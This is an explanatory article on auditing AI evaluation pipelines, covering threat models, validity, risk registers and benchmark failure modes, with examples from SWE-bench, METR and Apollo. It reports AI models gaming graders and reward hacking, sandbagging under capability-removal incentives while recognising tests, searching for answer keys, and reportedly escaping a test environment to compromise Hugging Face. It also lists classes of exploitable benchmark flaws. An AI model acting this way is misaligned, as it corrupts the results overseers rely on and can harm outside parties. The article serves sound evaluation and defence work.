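# Auditing AI Evaluation Pipelines: Threat Models, Accepted Risks and Stated Limits

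## What an evaluation pipeline is and what it means to audit one

An AI evaluation is a test in which an evaluator gives an AI system a task and applies a rule to its output. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, buyers use them to choose one, and governments use them to judge how dangerous a model might be. An evaluation pipeline is everything between a question about a model and the published result, including the tasks, the software that runs the model, the environment where the model works, the scoring, the logs, the analysis and the report. Auditing a pipeline means checking whether every part did what was needed for the published result to be true.

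Auditing an evaluation pipeline differs from auditing a model or a company. A model auditor uses evaluations, among other tools, to find out what a model can do or tends to do. A company auditor looks at who makes decisions and whether staff follow the firm's own rules. A pipeline auditor checks the evaluations themselves. These audits can reach different conclusions, since a sound pipeline may reliably show that a model is dangerous, and a well-run company may publish a wrong number because of a bug in a test script. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a 2012 handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates risk assessment at the level of the organisation, the business process and the single information system. A pipeline audit belongs mostly to the system level, though a fault there can easily have a cause at a higher level, such as a release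 date that left nobody time to read the logs.

### One coding task, from its text to the published sentence

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes a sample task in which an agent (a model that works through tools over many steps) has to repair a program that lets people log in with an empty password. Suppose an evaluator has 200 security repair tasks like this one and wants to publish the sentence "Model M repairs 60% of security bugs in open-source web software".

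The task text comes first, and it has to mention everything the scorer will check. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, showed what can happen when it doesn't. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests look in one particular place, a capable agent can fail by saving it somewhere else. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task, a working answer that passes all the checks, to prove that the task is solvable. It also says that when a frontier model scores zero over many attempts, this is more often a sign of a broken task than of a weak agent.

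Next, the harness passes the text to the model. The harness is the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries (Anthropic's term is "agent harness"). A score therefore measures the model and the harness together. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a restrictive harness can limit what a model achieves, so a sentence that names only Model M leaves out part of what the evaluator tested. The harness also has to stay the same throughout the evaluation. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents on production work, fixes the exact release numbers of the coding products it runs, because an unannounced update during the evaluation would change what is being tested.

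The agent then works in an isolated environment, usually a container or a virtual machine. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) gives each agent a remote virtual machine with four folders: read-only inputs, installed software, a single output folder where the agent may write, and reference answers the agent cannot see. For the login task, the environment must start in the same state on every attempt, prevent the agent from accessing the scorer's tests and the original developers' repair, and stop the agent's commands from affecting any real system.

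When the agent stops, the scorer decides whether the attempt succeeded. Here the scorer is a program that submits an empty password, then a missing one, and checks that the repaired software rejects both. It looks at the outcome, meaning the final state of the environment, and ignores the agent's closing message that the bug is fixed. A pass has to mean that the bug is gone, which is hard to ensure. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software issues, incomplete tests passed enough wrong repairs to make 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

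The log keeps the transcript, which records the agent's outputs, tool calls and intermediate results step by step. It must be complete, and the agent must be unable to edit it. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether the agent made a real repair or passed by luck. The log must also record the settings of the evaluation apparatus. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) give a robotics example in which a complete record of contact forces may support no safety claim because the sensor's calibration file is missing.

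Then comes the aggregate score. Models behave differently from run to run, so evaluators repeat each task, and the rule for combining the attempts matters a great deal. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts, independently each time, three attempts give:

- pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%
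- pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

Both numbers are correct and they describe the same agent. A report that prints one of them without the rule is close to useless.

The published sentence comes last. Singh and colleagues propose a form for such claims that separates the measured result from the conclusion about the outside world. The measured result is the property that the system showed in this environment, on the scenarios the evaluator ran, with this measurement procedure and this uncertainty. The conclusion about the outside world follows only as far as the stated assumptions support it. The pipeline's result is that Model M, with one harness, passed the tests for 60% of 200 chosen bugs. "60% of security bugs in open-source web software" is a conclusion about the outside world, and it needs an argument that the 200 bugs resemble the rest.

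That makes seven stages. If each had an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all seven were sound would be only about 70%. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, but the example illustrates why an auditor cannot check only the scorer.

### Integrity, validity and containment

Three properties help distinguish the largely unrelated ways an evaluation can go wrong. A result has integrity if the evaluator produced it as described. It has validity if it measures what its publisher says it measures. A test has containment if the model's actions stay inside the test environment and so harm nobody outside it.

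The airline section of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers, had integrity without validity. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct response is to refuse. Zhu and colleagues ran a trivial agent that returned empty responses, and it scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The software worked as documented and nobody had tampered with the run, but the trivial agent's score was almost no evidence that it could handle airline tickets.

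Validity problems can also push a score down. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. By Anthropic's account, this solution served the customer better than the expected answer. The fail is arguably fair if the test is meant to measure whether a model follows policy, but wrong if it is meant to measure whether the model solves the customer's problem.

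Integrity can fail even when the test is sound. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) cites a frontier laboratory that tried 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and then published the top scorer. Each vote may have been honest and each score accurate, but the highest of 27 scores is partly luck, and a report that omits the other 26 doesn't explain how the published score was selected.

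Containment means keeping a test from causing harm outside its environment. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* refers to reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment in 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. A test that harms a third party can still return an accurate score, and sealing the environment does not make a test meaningful. But an agent that can reach the outside world can often reach the answers too, so a containment failure is also a reason to doubt the test's integrity.

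Validity has received the most study. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written for third-party evaluators by a body of nine countries and the European Union, divides it in two. Construct validity means that the test measures the concept it claims to measure. External validity means that results from test conditions carry over to real ones. For tests of agents, Zhu and colleagues state a stricter pair of conditions:

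- *Task validity*: an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the target capability.
- *Outcome validity*: the scorer reports success if and only if the agent succeeded.

A check of ten popular agent benchmarks found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and limitations in the reporting of all ten. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that only about half of the papers presenting them discussed validity.

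### Threat modelling on a pipeline

Auditors need a way to find faults before they affect a result. Most borrow threat modelling from computer security, where engineers work out in advance how a system could fail or be attacked. The usual method is a set of four questions, which the security consultant Adam Shostack sets out in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024).

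The answer to "What are we working on?" is a diagram of the system. For a pipeline, it shows the seven stages, arrows for what passes between them, and the trust boundaries, which are lines across which data or commands pass between parties or components that should not automatically trust each other. One boundary runs around the tested agent. *BenchShield* (2026), a system for checking agent evaluations, treats the agent, its workspace and most code supplied with the task as untrusted, and the machine that hosts the test as trusted. It also assumes that the operating system and the container software enforce the controls they report. Another boundary runs between the evaluator and the model's owner. An evaluator who tests a proprietary model through the owner's interface sends every test question to the owner in plain text, as *Double Blind Evals* notes, and must trust that none of them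 ends up in training data.

The exact wording of this question matters for evaluations. Packt's *How To Use This Book*, an online introduction to Shostack's textbook, has an older version, "What are you building?". Shostack now prefers "working on" because "building" pushes teams to analyse the whole system, including finished parts that are hard to change. The newer wording is sensible for a software team but riskier for evaluators, who routinely take over a benchmark from one group and a harness from another, because the published sentence depends on the inherited stages as much as on the new ones.

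Asking "What can go wrong?" should produce a long list, only part of which involves malice. NIST counts hostile attacks, human error, equipment and software failures, and disasters as sources of threat. For AI evaluations, it helps to distinguish threats from failure modes. A threat is a way some actor, including the tested model, could make a result wrong or a test harmful, for example by reading the hidden tests. A failure mode is a way a result could mislead its user, whether or not anyone intends it, for example because a task omits a file location.

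The answer to "What are we going to do about it?" is a mitigation, which lowers the likelihood or severity of a problem, or sometimes a decision to do nothing. According to Shostack, "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check that a diagram existed and that somebody had found some threats, and grew to cover whether anyone fixed them. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by security practitioners, sets the standard at a "good enough" job instead. This last question is the most useful for a pipeline because an evaluator can answer it by experiment, as Zhu and colleagues did when they ran an agent that does nothing and checked its score.

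### Risk and the four ways to treat it

A long list of threats needs an order of priority. The common formula is

risk = likelihood × severity.

NIST more carefully calls risk "typically a function of" the harm and its likelihood, without saying that the two must be multiplied. It also splits likelihood into the chance that an event happens and the chance that it does damage if it happens.

To use invented numbers for the login task again, suppose agents in a test run have a 30% chance of being able to reach the reference repairs and a 50% chance of using them if they can, and that using them inflates the score by 10 percentage points. The expected error is 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5 points. This is the inherent risk, meaning the risk before any mitigation. If the evaluator moves the repairs to another machine and the chance of access falls to 2%, the expected error falls to 0.1 points, which is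 the residual risk. Singh and colleagues list a record of residual risk as one of the eight components of a test environment, alongside its boundary and its monitoring.

Multiplying two estimates produces a risk figure that looks more precise than the estimates are. NIST warns that risk assessments are often not precise instruments of measurement, and that their usefulness is "bounded in time" because systems and threats change. It also describes threat shifting, in which an adversary responds to a safeguard by changing its timing, target or method. A tested agent may do something similar without hostile intent, by trying another route when one is blocked, so closing one gap can make it more likely that another is exploited. A single risk figure can also hide differences in kind. A small expected error in an evaluation score and a small chance of breaking into a stranger's server do not belong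 on one scale, which is a good reason to rank containment risks separately.

There are four standard treatments for a risk, which Shostack lists in slightly different words:

- *Avoid* it by removing its source, for example by dropping every task whose solution is public.
- *Reduce* it with a mitigation, such as moving the reference repairs to another machine.
- *Transfer* it to somebody else, by contract or insurance.
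- *Accept* it, and proceed with the risk known and recorded.

Transferring pipeline risks to another party usually works poorly. A hosting company can agree to pay for the damage if its isolation fails, but a contract can't correct a wrong score.

### The documents that come out of it

The practice produces three documents. A threat table lists each threat or failure mode with the stage it affects and its mitigation. If a team adds owners, status and review dates, the table becomes a risk register. NIST cautions against matching each threat to a single weakness in such lists, since real failures tend to involve several weaknesses in sequence, and recommends including short scenarios as well. The record of accepted risks lists the residual risks the organisation decided to proceed with and names the person who had the authority to make each decision and made it. The limitations document is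 the public one. It gives the conditions under which the result holds and lists the non-claims, which are conclusions that readers might draw but the evidence does not support.

One problem can appear in all of these documents. In the login example, the threat table lists access to the reference repairs, with the separate machine as the mitigation. The record of accepted risks lists the remaining 2% and a name. The limitations document contains a caveat that a small share of passes might reflect access to the answer, and a non-claim that the result does not show whether Model M can find bugs that nobody has pointed out to it.

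### Where the practice comes from

Most of this is older than modern AI evaluation. Shostack writes that much of the important early work on threat modelling was done at Microsoft between about 1999 and 2012, and he dates his own questions to 2006 to 2014. The US government's method for assessing information-security risk goes back to NIST's *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (2002), which the 2012 handbook replaced. Machine learning added model cards, which are short documents in which a developer states what a model is for and where it falls short, and internal algorithmic audits, in which a company examines its own systems. Singh and colleagues credit both with preserving the information about intended use and limitations that a reader needs to interpret a result.

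Guidance on the evaluation pipeline itself is recent and incomplete. When NIST asked for comments by March 31, 2026 on a draft about automated benchmarks, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers how to choose, run and debug an automated evaluation. It does not cover how to interpret results or evaluate agents, and it refers readers to other documents for agent evaluations.

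## What can corrupt an evaluation result

A problem is a failure mode if the result would still be wrong when everyone involved, including the tested model, was trying to get it right, and a threat if it wouldn't. A task text that omits a file location the scorer checks is a failure mode, because good faith doesn't supply the missing information. An agent altering the record of its own test is a threat, because the error comes from what the agent did.

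Evaluators don't have to settle the contested question of whether a model can intend anything. NIST takes the position that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. For planning defences, it is more useful to ask whether the source of an error would adapt to a fix. An error in the task text stays fixed once corrected, but a threat can change form, whether it comes from an agent trained to get high scores or from a developer with a product to sell.

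The direction of an error also matters. An inflated score on a coding benchmark makes the developer's model look better than it is. On a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, a low score supports release, so errors that lower the score are the dangerous ones. The table sorts the main dangers by who or what causes them, using the pipeline stages from the login example.

| Source | Danger | Stage it enters | Effect on the score | Does anyone need to intend it? |
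|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training on test items | Task text | Raises | No |
| Developer | Selective reporting | Published sentence | Raises; lowers where a low score is welcome | Usually |
| Tested model | Solution contamination (access to information that improperly reveals the answer) | Environment | Raises | No |
| Tested model | Grader gaming (a high score through a gap in the scorer, without the intended task) | Scorer | Raises | Yes, in the sense above |
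| Tested model | Deliberate underperformance | The agent's run in the environment | Lowers | Yes, in the sense above |
| Evaluator | Broken tasks | Task text and scorer | Mostly lowers | No |
| Evaluator | Harness errors | Harness | Mostly lowers | No |
| Evaluator | Undisclosed settings | Harness and published sentence | Either | Sometimes |
| Third party | Faults in a hosting service | Link between harness and model | Lowers | No |
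| Third party | Altered data or software | Environment | Either | Sometimes |

### The developer

A developer can corrupt a result before the evaluation begins by training the model on the test items. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the best-documented case. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects, and many developers train on the code of such projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. It gave GPT-5 the task, the reference fix and 15 turns to draw out details. One judge model rated how much task-specific information the answers contained, and a second checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed too much. For some tasks, each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem.

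This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points that was worth or whether anyone cheated. A developer who collects public code in bulk will pick up these solutions without trying, so the table lists training on test items as something that can happen unintentionally. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder form of the deliberate version, in which a developer tunes a model on a benchmark's format and environment. The paper also offers the hypothesis that even general knowledge of how benchmarks work could raise scores without exposure to any test items.

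Selective reporting happens at the other end of the pipeline, and there is less evidence for it because unpublished results are hard to count. The 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena are an unusual case because the number is known. More often, outsiders can see only where selection could happen. METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI agents can complete, evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement. METR discloses at the top of its published account that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it. Nothing suggests that they removed a finding, but readers cannot check, so METR was right to put the note there.

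Tasks can also go missing for innocent reasons. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, attributes to infrastructure trouble. If a model passes 70% of the 477, its score on the full set would be between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how it did on the other 23. That range is harmless if the report gives the number of tasks. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether tasks were missing because of a technical fault or left out to improve the score.

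### The tested model

In solution contamination, the model gets the answer during the test rather than by training on test items. OpenAI uses "contamination" for both. The coding model IQuest-Coder, with 40 billion parameters, beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench in this way. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a misconfigured environment included each project's later history, including the existing fixes. The model's developer had claimed a score of 81.4%, but about a quarter of the correct answers were copies. If the model would otherwise have failed all of those tasks, its score would have been about 61%.

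In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley demonstrated grader gaming by running an agent built to exploit weaknesses in eight well-known agent benchmarks. The agent solved none of the tasks, but *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it scored 100% on five of the benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general assistants) and 73% on OSWorld (a test of desktop computer use).

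The paper followed in May. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, extended the work to ten benchmarks with an automated auditor called BenchJack, which drives a coding agent through three steps. The agent maps how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, searches for weaknesses, and then builds a working demonstration. To count, the demonstration had to go through the benchmark's official entry point and rely only on information and actions available to a tested model. It exceeded 90% on nine of the ten benchmarks. The auditor also listed 219 separate flaws, which fall into eight classes. Three concern the environment:

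- The agent and the scorer share an environment or even a process.
- The reference answers are within the agent's reach.
- The agent has permissions that the task doesn't require.

The other five concern the scorer:

- It executes material that the agent supplied.
- It relies on a judge model that text in the agent's answer can sway.
- It matches answers too loosely.
- Its logic gives full marks for something easier than the task.
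- It trusts output that the agent could have altered.

The total of 219 flaws is a poor guide to severity. Most of the flaws affect either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task can do more damage than dozens that affect only one. Shared environments and trust in alterable output were the classes that most often affected a whole benchmark.

Wang and colleagues show what score a benchmark would give to an agent that does no work, but not that any published score came about that way. How often models take such shortcuts unprompted must be measured separately. They also deliberately chose ten popular benchmarks, so their results provide little evidence about private tests.

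A second coding agent patched each benchmark, and in almost every case the original demonstration then scored close to zero. But when BenchJack audited the patched versions again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten. Three rounds of patching and re-auditing brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. The four had stronger isolation and stricter handling of outputs from the start. Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks that run the agent and the scorer in the same process have to be redesigned. Nearly all of the patches would have passed a test that only re-ran the original demonstration, which is the practical reason for separating threats from failure modes.

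Grader gaming also changes the results of careful evaluators. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human expert if a model is expected to complete it half the time. METR's staff start six runs of each task, flag suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual reading, and have several people review the flagged runs before settling the scores, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. GPT-5.4's time horizon was initially estimated at roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR counted only successes free of reward hacking, OpenAI's term, broader than grader gaming, for earning credit through unintended shortcuts.

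An estimate can halve like this even if fewer than half of the runs are bad. METR fits a curve of success against task length, and its estimate is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Few tasks in the set are very long (METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks), so disqualifying a few successes on long tasks can probably move the crossing point a lot.

The next such case was more extreme. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives a horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counts the cheated attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. The lower number may not be the true one, because scoring a cheated attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly. Nobody knows whether it could have, because it didn't try. The lower number is safer for claims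 about what the model has shown it can do, but it could be too low for claims about what the model can't do.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, lowers the score. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, lists sandbagging to avoid the removal of capabilities among GPT-5's behaviours. Apollo again gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly. The model understood that a high score could lead to the removal of the capability or block its release, and it stood to gain by scoring below 50%. OpenAI reports in the system card that GPT-5.5 answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. It was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of Apollo's tasks of this type.

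The 99.6% score may mean that the model has no tendency to sandbag, or that it noticed a test for sandbagging and behaved accordingly. The score alone can't show which. In 52% of the samples where the model had a reason to underperform, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, and in some samples it explicitly named the kind of test. In the comparison condition, without the incentive, the share was 0%. The 52% counts only awareness that the model wrote down, so the real share could be higher.

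Apollo could look for sandbagging because it had a baseline from the model's performance on the same questions without the incentive. An evaluator measuring a dangerous capability for the first time has no such baseline, and a model that holds back looks much like one that can't do the task. Refusals cause a similar problem, even when the model isn't deliberately hiding its ability. If a developer's safeguards make the model decline half of a set of cyber tasks, the score reflects the safeguards as much as the model's skill. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report how many samples refusals affected.

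### The evaluator

Most errors by evaluators need no ill will from anyone, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how common they can be. Its engineers picked 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that the o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one independently, and a further team checked every issue that they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

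- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of implementation that the task text never gave, such as the name of a new function.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions that the task text didn't ask for.
- In 5.1%, the faults were of other kinds.

Nearly all of these faults lower scores because they cause correct work to fail. Wang and colleagues cite the same audit as evidence that incorrect solutions could pass, but OpenAI reported the reverse. Incorrect solutions do pass on this benchmark, but the evidence for that comes from Zhu and colleagues' study of its incomplete tests.

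The 59.4% also can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the problems for their difficulty, and broken problems are difficult. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If none of the 82 could be passed honestly, a perfect engineer would score about 84%, compared with the best published score at the time of 80.9%.

The two errors on this benchmark, contamination and unfair tests, can offset each other. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the task text doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included, from memory, roughly which release of the software had introduced it. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had improved over the preceding six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory may not explain all 31 solutions. To the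 extent that it does, contamination raised the score while unfair tests lowered it, and the score may have ended up near the right value only because the errors offset each other. Readers can't work out the net effect without knowing the size of each error as well as its direction.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that led to the withdrawal. An automated filter checked the 731 public tasks, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents then examined the flagged tasks in the original code, with a researcher making the final judgment, and confirmed 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged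 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The 445 tasks that the filter passed got no such review, so the true share may be higher. But the reviewers could see the filter's analysis after forming a first view, which may have made some of them more likely to agree with it.

Three of the four main kinds of fault lower the score: overly strict tests, prompts that omit requirements, and prompts that point towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth, tests that check too little of the requested feature, raises it. The two reviews disagree most about this fourth kind, which the engineers name as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

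Some scores must have been inflated, because the best models had reached 80.3% on a test where at most 72.6% of the tasks were sound. A model that passed every sound task would still have needed nearly 8 points from broken ones to reach 80.3%, or 14 by the engineers' count. Models could have got those points by submitting incomplete fixes that weak tests accept, or by guessing or remembering details that the prompt left out. Analysts outside OpenAI had also lost confidence in the benchmark. The Decoder notes that Artificial Analysis had removed it from its coding agent index in mid-June.

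Even sound tests may measure something narrower than the published claim. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, covering 95 of its 500 issues, to review patches written by AI agents and the original human patches. The maintainers would not have merged many of the agents' patches that passed the tests. The pass rate therefore overstates how often agents write patches that maintainers would merge, though this doesn't prove that the tests are faulty, since a maintainer may reject working code for its style.

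Harness errors are less visible than broken tasks because readers of the results rarely see the harness. Epoch AI compared each model's scores on SWE-bench Verified under different harnesses. According to The Decoder's reading of Epoch's chart, changing the harness moved the score by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Both differences are larger than the 6-point rise in the benchmark's best score over six months. Epoch considers the harness the most important choice in setting up this kind of test.

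This can happen even when neither harness is faulty, since a restrictive one can hold a model back. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks when the harness condensed the model's earlier work to keep the important parts available. Budgets have a similar effect. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit in its cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. Reporting the lower result without the budget would badly mislead readers about the danger.

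Some settings matter much less. Epoch also varied the prompt and the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which was not a statistically significant difference. With so few questions, the standard error of a score around 77% is about 3 points, so an evaluator could easily mistake noise of that size for an effect of the prompt.

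### Third parties

Many evaluators send their prompts to a company that hosts the model, and that company's faults affect the score. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, with four runs each. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some hosts and below 40% through others. Some hosts returned errors because of traffic limits, some cut answers short, and some set a lower maximum answer length than they advertised. One host never received the setting for how long the model should reason, so its three reasoning levels all performed the same.

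These faults lower scores, and Epoch found them more often with new models, when interest in the results is greatest. But part of the gap comes from Epoch's scoring rule. Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and marked the question wrong if they all failed, which suited an experiment about hosts. For its published results, Epoch normally makes sure that no errors remain.

Altered data is a more speculative danger. An agent in a security test may consult vulnerability databases, code repositories and outside tools. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that these sources could return incorrect or maliciously crafted material, and that current benchmarks don't control for this. They cite no case in which someone tampered with a source to change a score. Such material could lower the score by misleading the agent or raise it by giving away the answer. Until someone documents a case,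 this probably deserves a line in the threat table and much less effort than checking the host.

### Permitted browsing and unreported retries

Sorting errors by source works well when one party clearly causes the error, but errors from web browsing are harder to classify. If the task text allows an agent to search the web and the agent finds a page with the answer to the test question, it has broken no rule. NIST cites a finding by the evaluation company Scale AI that models looked up benchmark answers, and that performance fell by about 15% when Scale blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks.

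A looked-up answer doesn't support the claim that a model can solve such problems, whether or not looking it up counts as cheating. The evaluator left the answers within reach and gave the model permission to search, so the error is best classified among the evaluator's failure modes, as a badly specified task that results in solution contamination. Cheating matters for a different claim, that the model disregards its instructions. To support that claim, an evaluator needs to show that the model broke an explicit rule.

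This answer is harder to apply to BrowseComp, because the benchmark tests whether agents can find obscure information online and the evaluator therefore can't forbid searching. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe agents that, after processing about 30 million tokens, began to recognise that they were in a test and searched for the benchmark itself. Nobody publishes a BrowseComp score to claim that a model can find BrowseComp's answers, even though an answer key is arguably obscure information too and the agents were good at finding it. The table should also list this case as a threat, whatever the agents' motives, because they changed their approach when the intended one wasn't working. Blocking one website won't be enough when others carry copies, and Epoch notes that a blocklist needs continuous maintenance.

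An unreported retry can inflate a score by accident or through deception. If an agent succeeds in 75% of independent attempts and the harness gives it a second attempt whenever the first fails, its score rises to 1 − 0.25² ≈ 94%. This is a failure mode if the retry was a default setting that the evaluator never noticed, and a threat if a developer reran the failures on purpose and left that out of the report. Readers can't distinguish the two cases from the score alone.

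Accidents and deliberate misreporting need different remedies. OpenAI includes attempts and retries among the details that a report should give. A required line for them would fix accidents, because the evaluator would have to check. It would do little against someone willing to leave the line blank or falsify it. Guarding against that requires a complete log held by someone who does not benefit from the score.

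The statement "We retried only technical errors" can be honest but incomplete, so evaluators also have to specify which errors qualified. Retrying a request that hit the host's rate limit is neutral. But Epoch also saw requests run past a ten-minute limit and, occasionally, a model repeat part of its own answer until it ran out of space. If the model causes a timeout by repeating itself and the harness counts it as a technical error, the retry gives the model a second chance at a task it had failed.

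## Tables of threats and mitigations

An evaluator who knows that an unreported retry can inflate a score has to record that threat, usually as a row in a table, so that someone else can check it and act on it. The example row below uses invented details and runs vertically to fit the page. In this example, the evaluator wants to report how often an agent succeeds on its first attempt.

| Field | Entry |
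|---|---|
| Pipeline stage | Harness |
| Threat or failure mode | The harness gives the agent a second attempt after a failure |
| Consequence for the claim | An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts scores about 94% |
| Mitigation | The harness retries only after a fixed list of technical errors, and the log keeps every attempt |
| Evidence that the mitigation works | A colleague compared every retry in the log with the list and found none outside it |
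| Status | In place, checked once |
| Residual risk | An agent that causes a timeout by repeating itself still gets a second chance. This happened in 1% of attempts, so it can add at most 1 percentage point |
| Owner | The engineer who maintains the harness |

A table with columns only for stage, threat, consequence and mitigation is just a to-do list. A reader deciding whether to trust the published number also needs columns for the evidence, the status, the residual risk and the owner, who is a named person able to change that part of the pipeline.

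*BenchShield* has a sensible rule for how finely to divide the rows. Two failures belong in the same category only if they cross the same boundary and need the same evidence and the same repair. Suppose one agent reads the hidden tests in a shared folder and another finds them in a log left over from an earlier run. Both have seen the tests, but the first failure is fixed by separating the folders and the second by clearing the logs, so the table needs two rows. BenchShield also has a category for whether the accepted evidence has the benchmark's intended meaning. Isolation generally can't settle that, so the system records the gap as an open item for review. The table can include a threat with no technical mitigation, provided the row is marked that way.

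A useful entry in the consequence field names the models it applies to, or at least gives a range, because the same fault can affect models very differently. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, measured the effects of 15 failure modes on eight cybersecurity benchmarks and ten models. The settings of one benchmark, RedSage-Bench, stopped a model's output at the first line break. The open-weight model Qwen3.6 produces a line break in its reasoning before it reaches an answer, so its outputs were empty, and fixing the fault raised its score by 85.9 points. The other nine models were unaffected, so the average effect of 8.6 points doesn't describe any of the ten. Disagreement between the programs that extract answers from a model's text affected eight models, with a median effect of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7.

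Evidence that someone carried out a mitigation doesn't show that it works. A common way to find wrong answer keys is to flag questions where most models disagree with the key. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions this way and had an automated checker look up 998 of them. It confirmed 238 errors (23.8%) and rejected 653 flags as false alarms. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, 2025) reports up to 84% precision for a method that guides experts to flawed questions on nine benchmarks. These results come from different methods and benchmarks, so an evaluator can't use either number in the table for another benchmark. Precision also doesn't measure how many flawed questions a method missed.

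If a mitigation changes only extraction or scoring, the evaluator can isolate its effect exactly by rescoring stored outputs, without running the model again. A mitigation that changes the prompt requires new outputs, which also vary for other reasons.

For agents that may look for the answers, Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest canary tokens, which are random values hidden where an honest agent has no reason to look. An agent that reproduces one has accessed something it shouldn't have. An untouched canary is weaker evidence, because the agent may have reached the answers another way. They also suggest paying for a deliberate attack on the test environment and treating it as effectively secure if, say, $10,000 of computation fails to break it. They call this a coarse proxy, but the residual-risk field can at least record how much was spent on the failed attack.

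### BenchRisk

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, turned a table like this into a scoring system. BenchRisk lists 57 failure modes and 196 mitigations, which the team collected while working through 26 language-model benchmarks. It gives each benchmark points for the mitigations it has adopted. The process adapts NIST's 2012 handbook on risk assessment, with these definitions:

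- A *failure mode* is a way in which a benchmark could give its user faulty information for a real-world decision.
- *Reliability* is a benchmark's ability to inform such decisions in a stated context, for a specified time and without failures.
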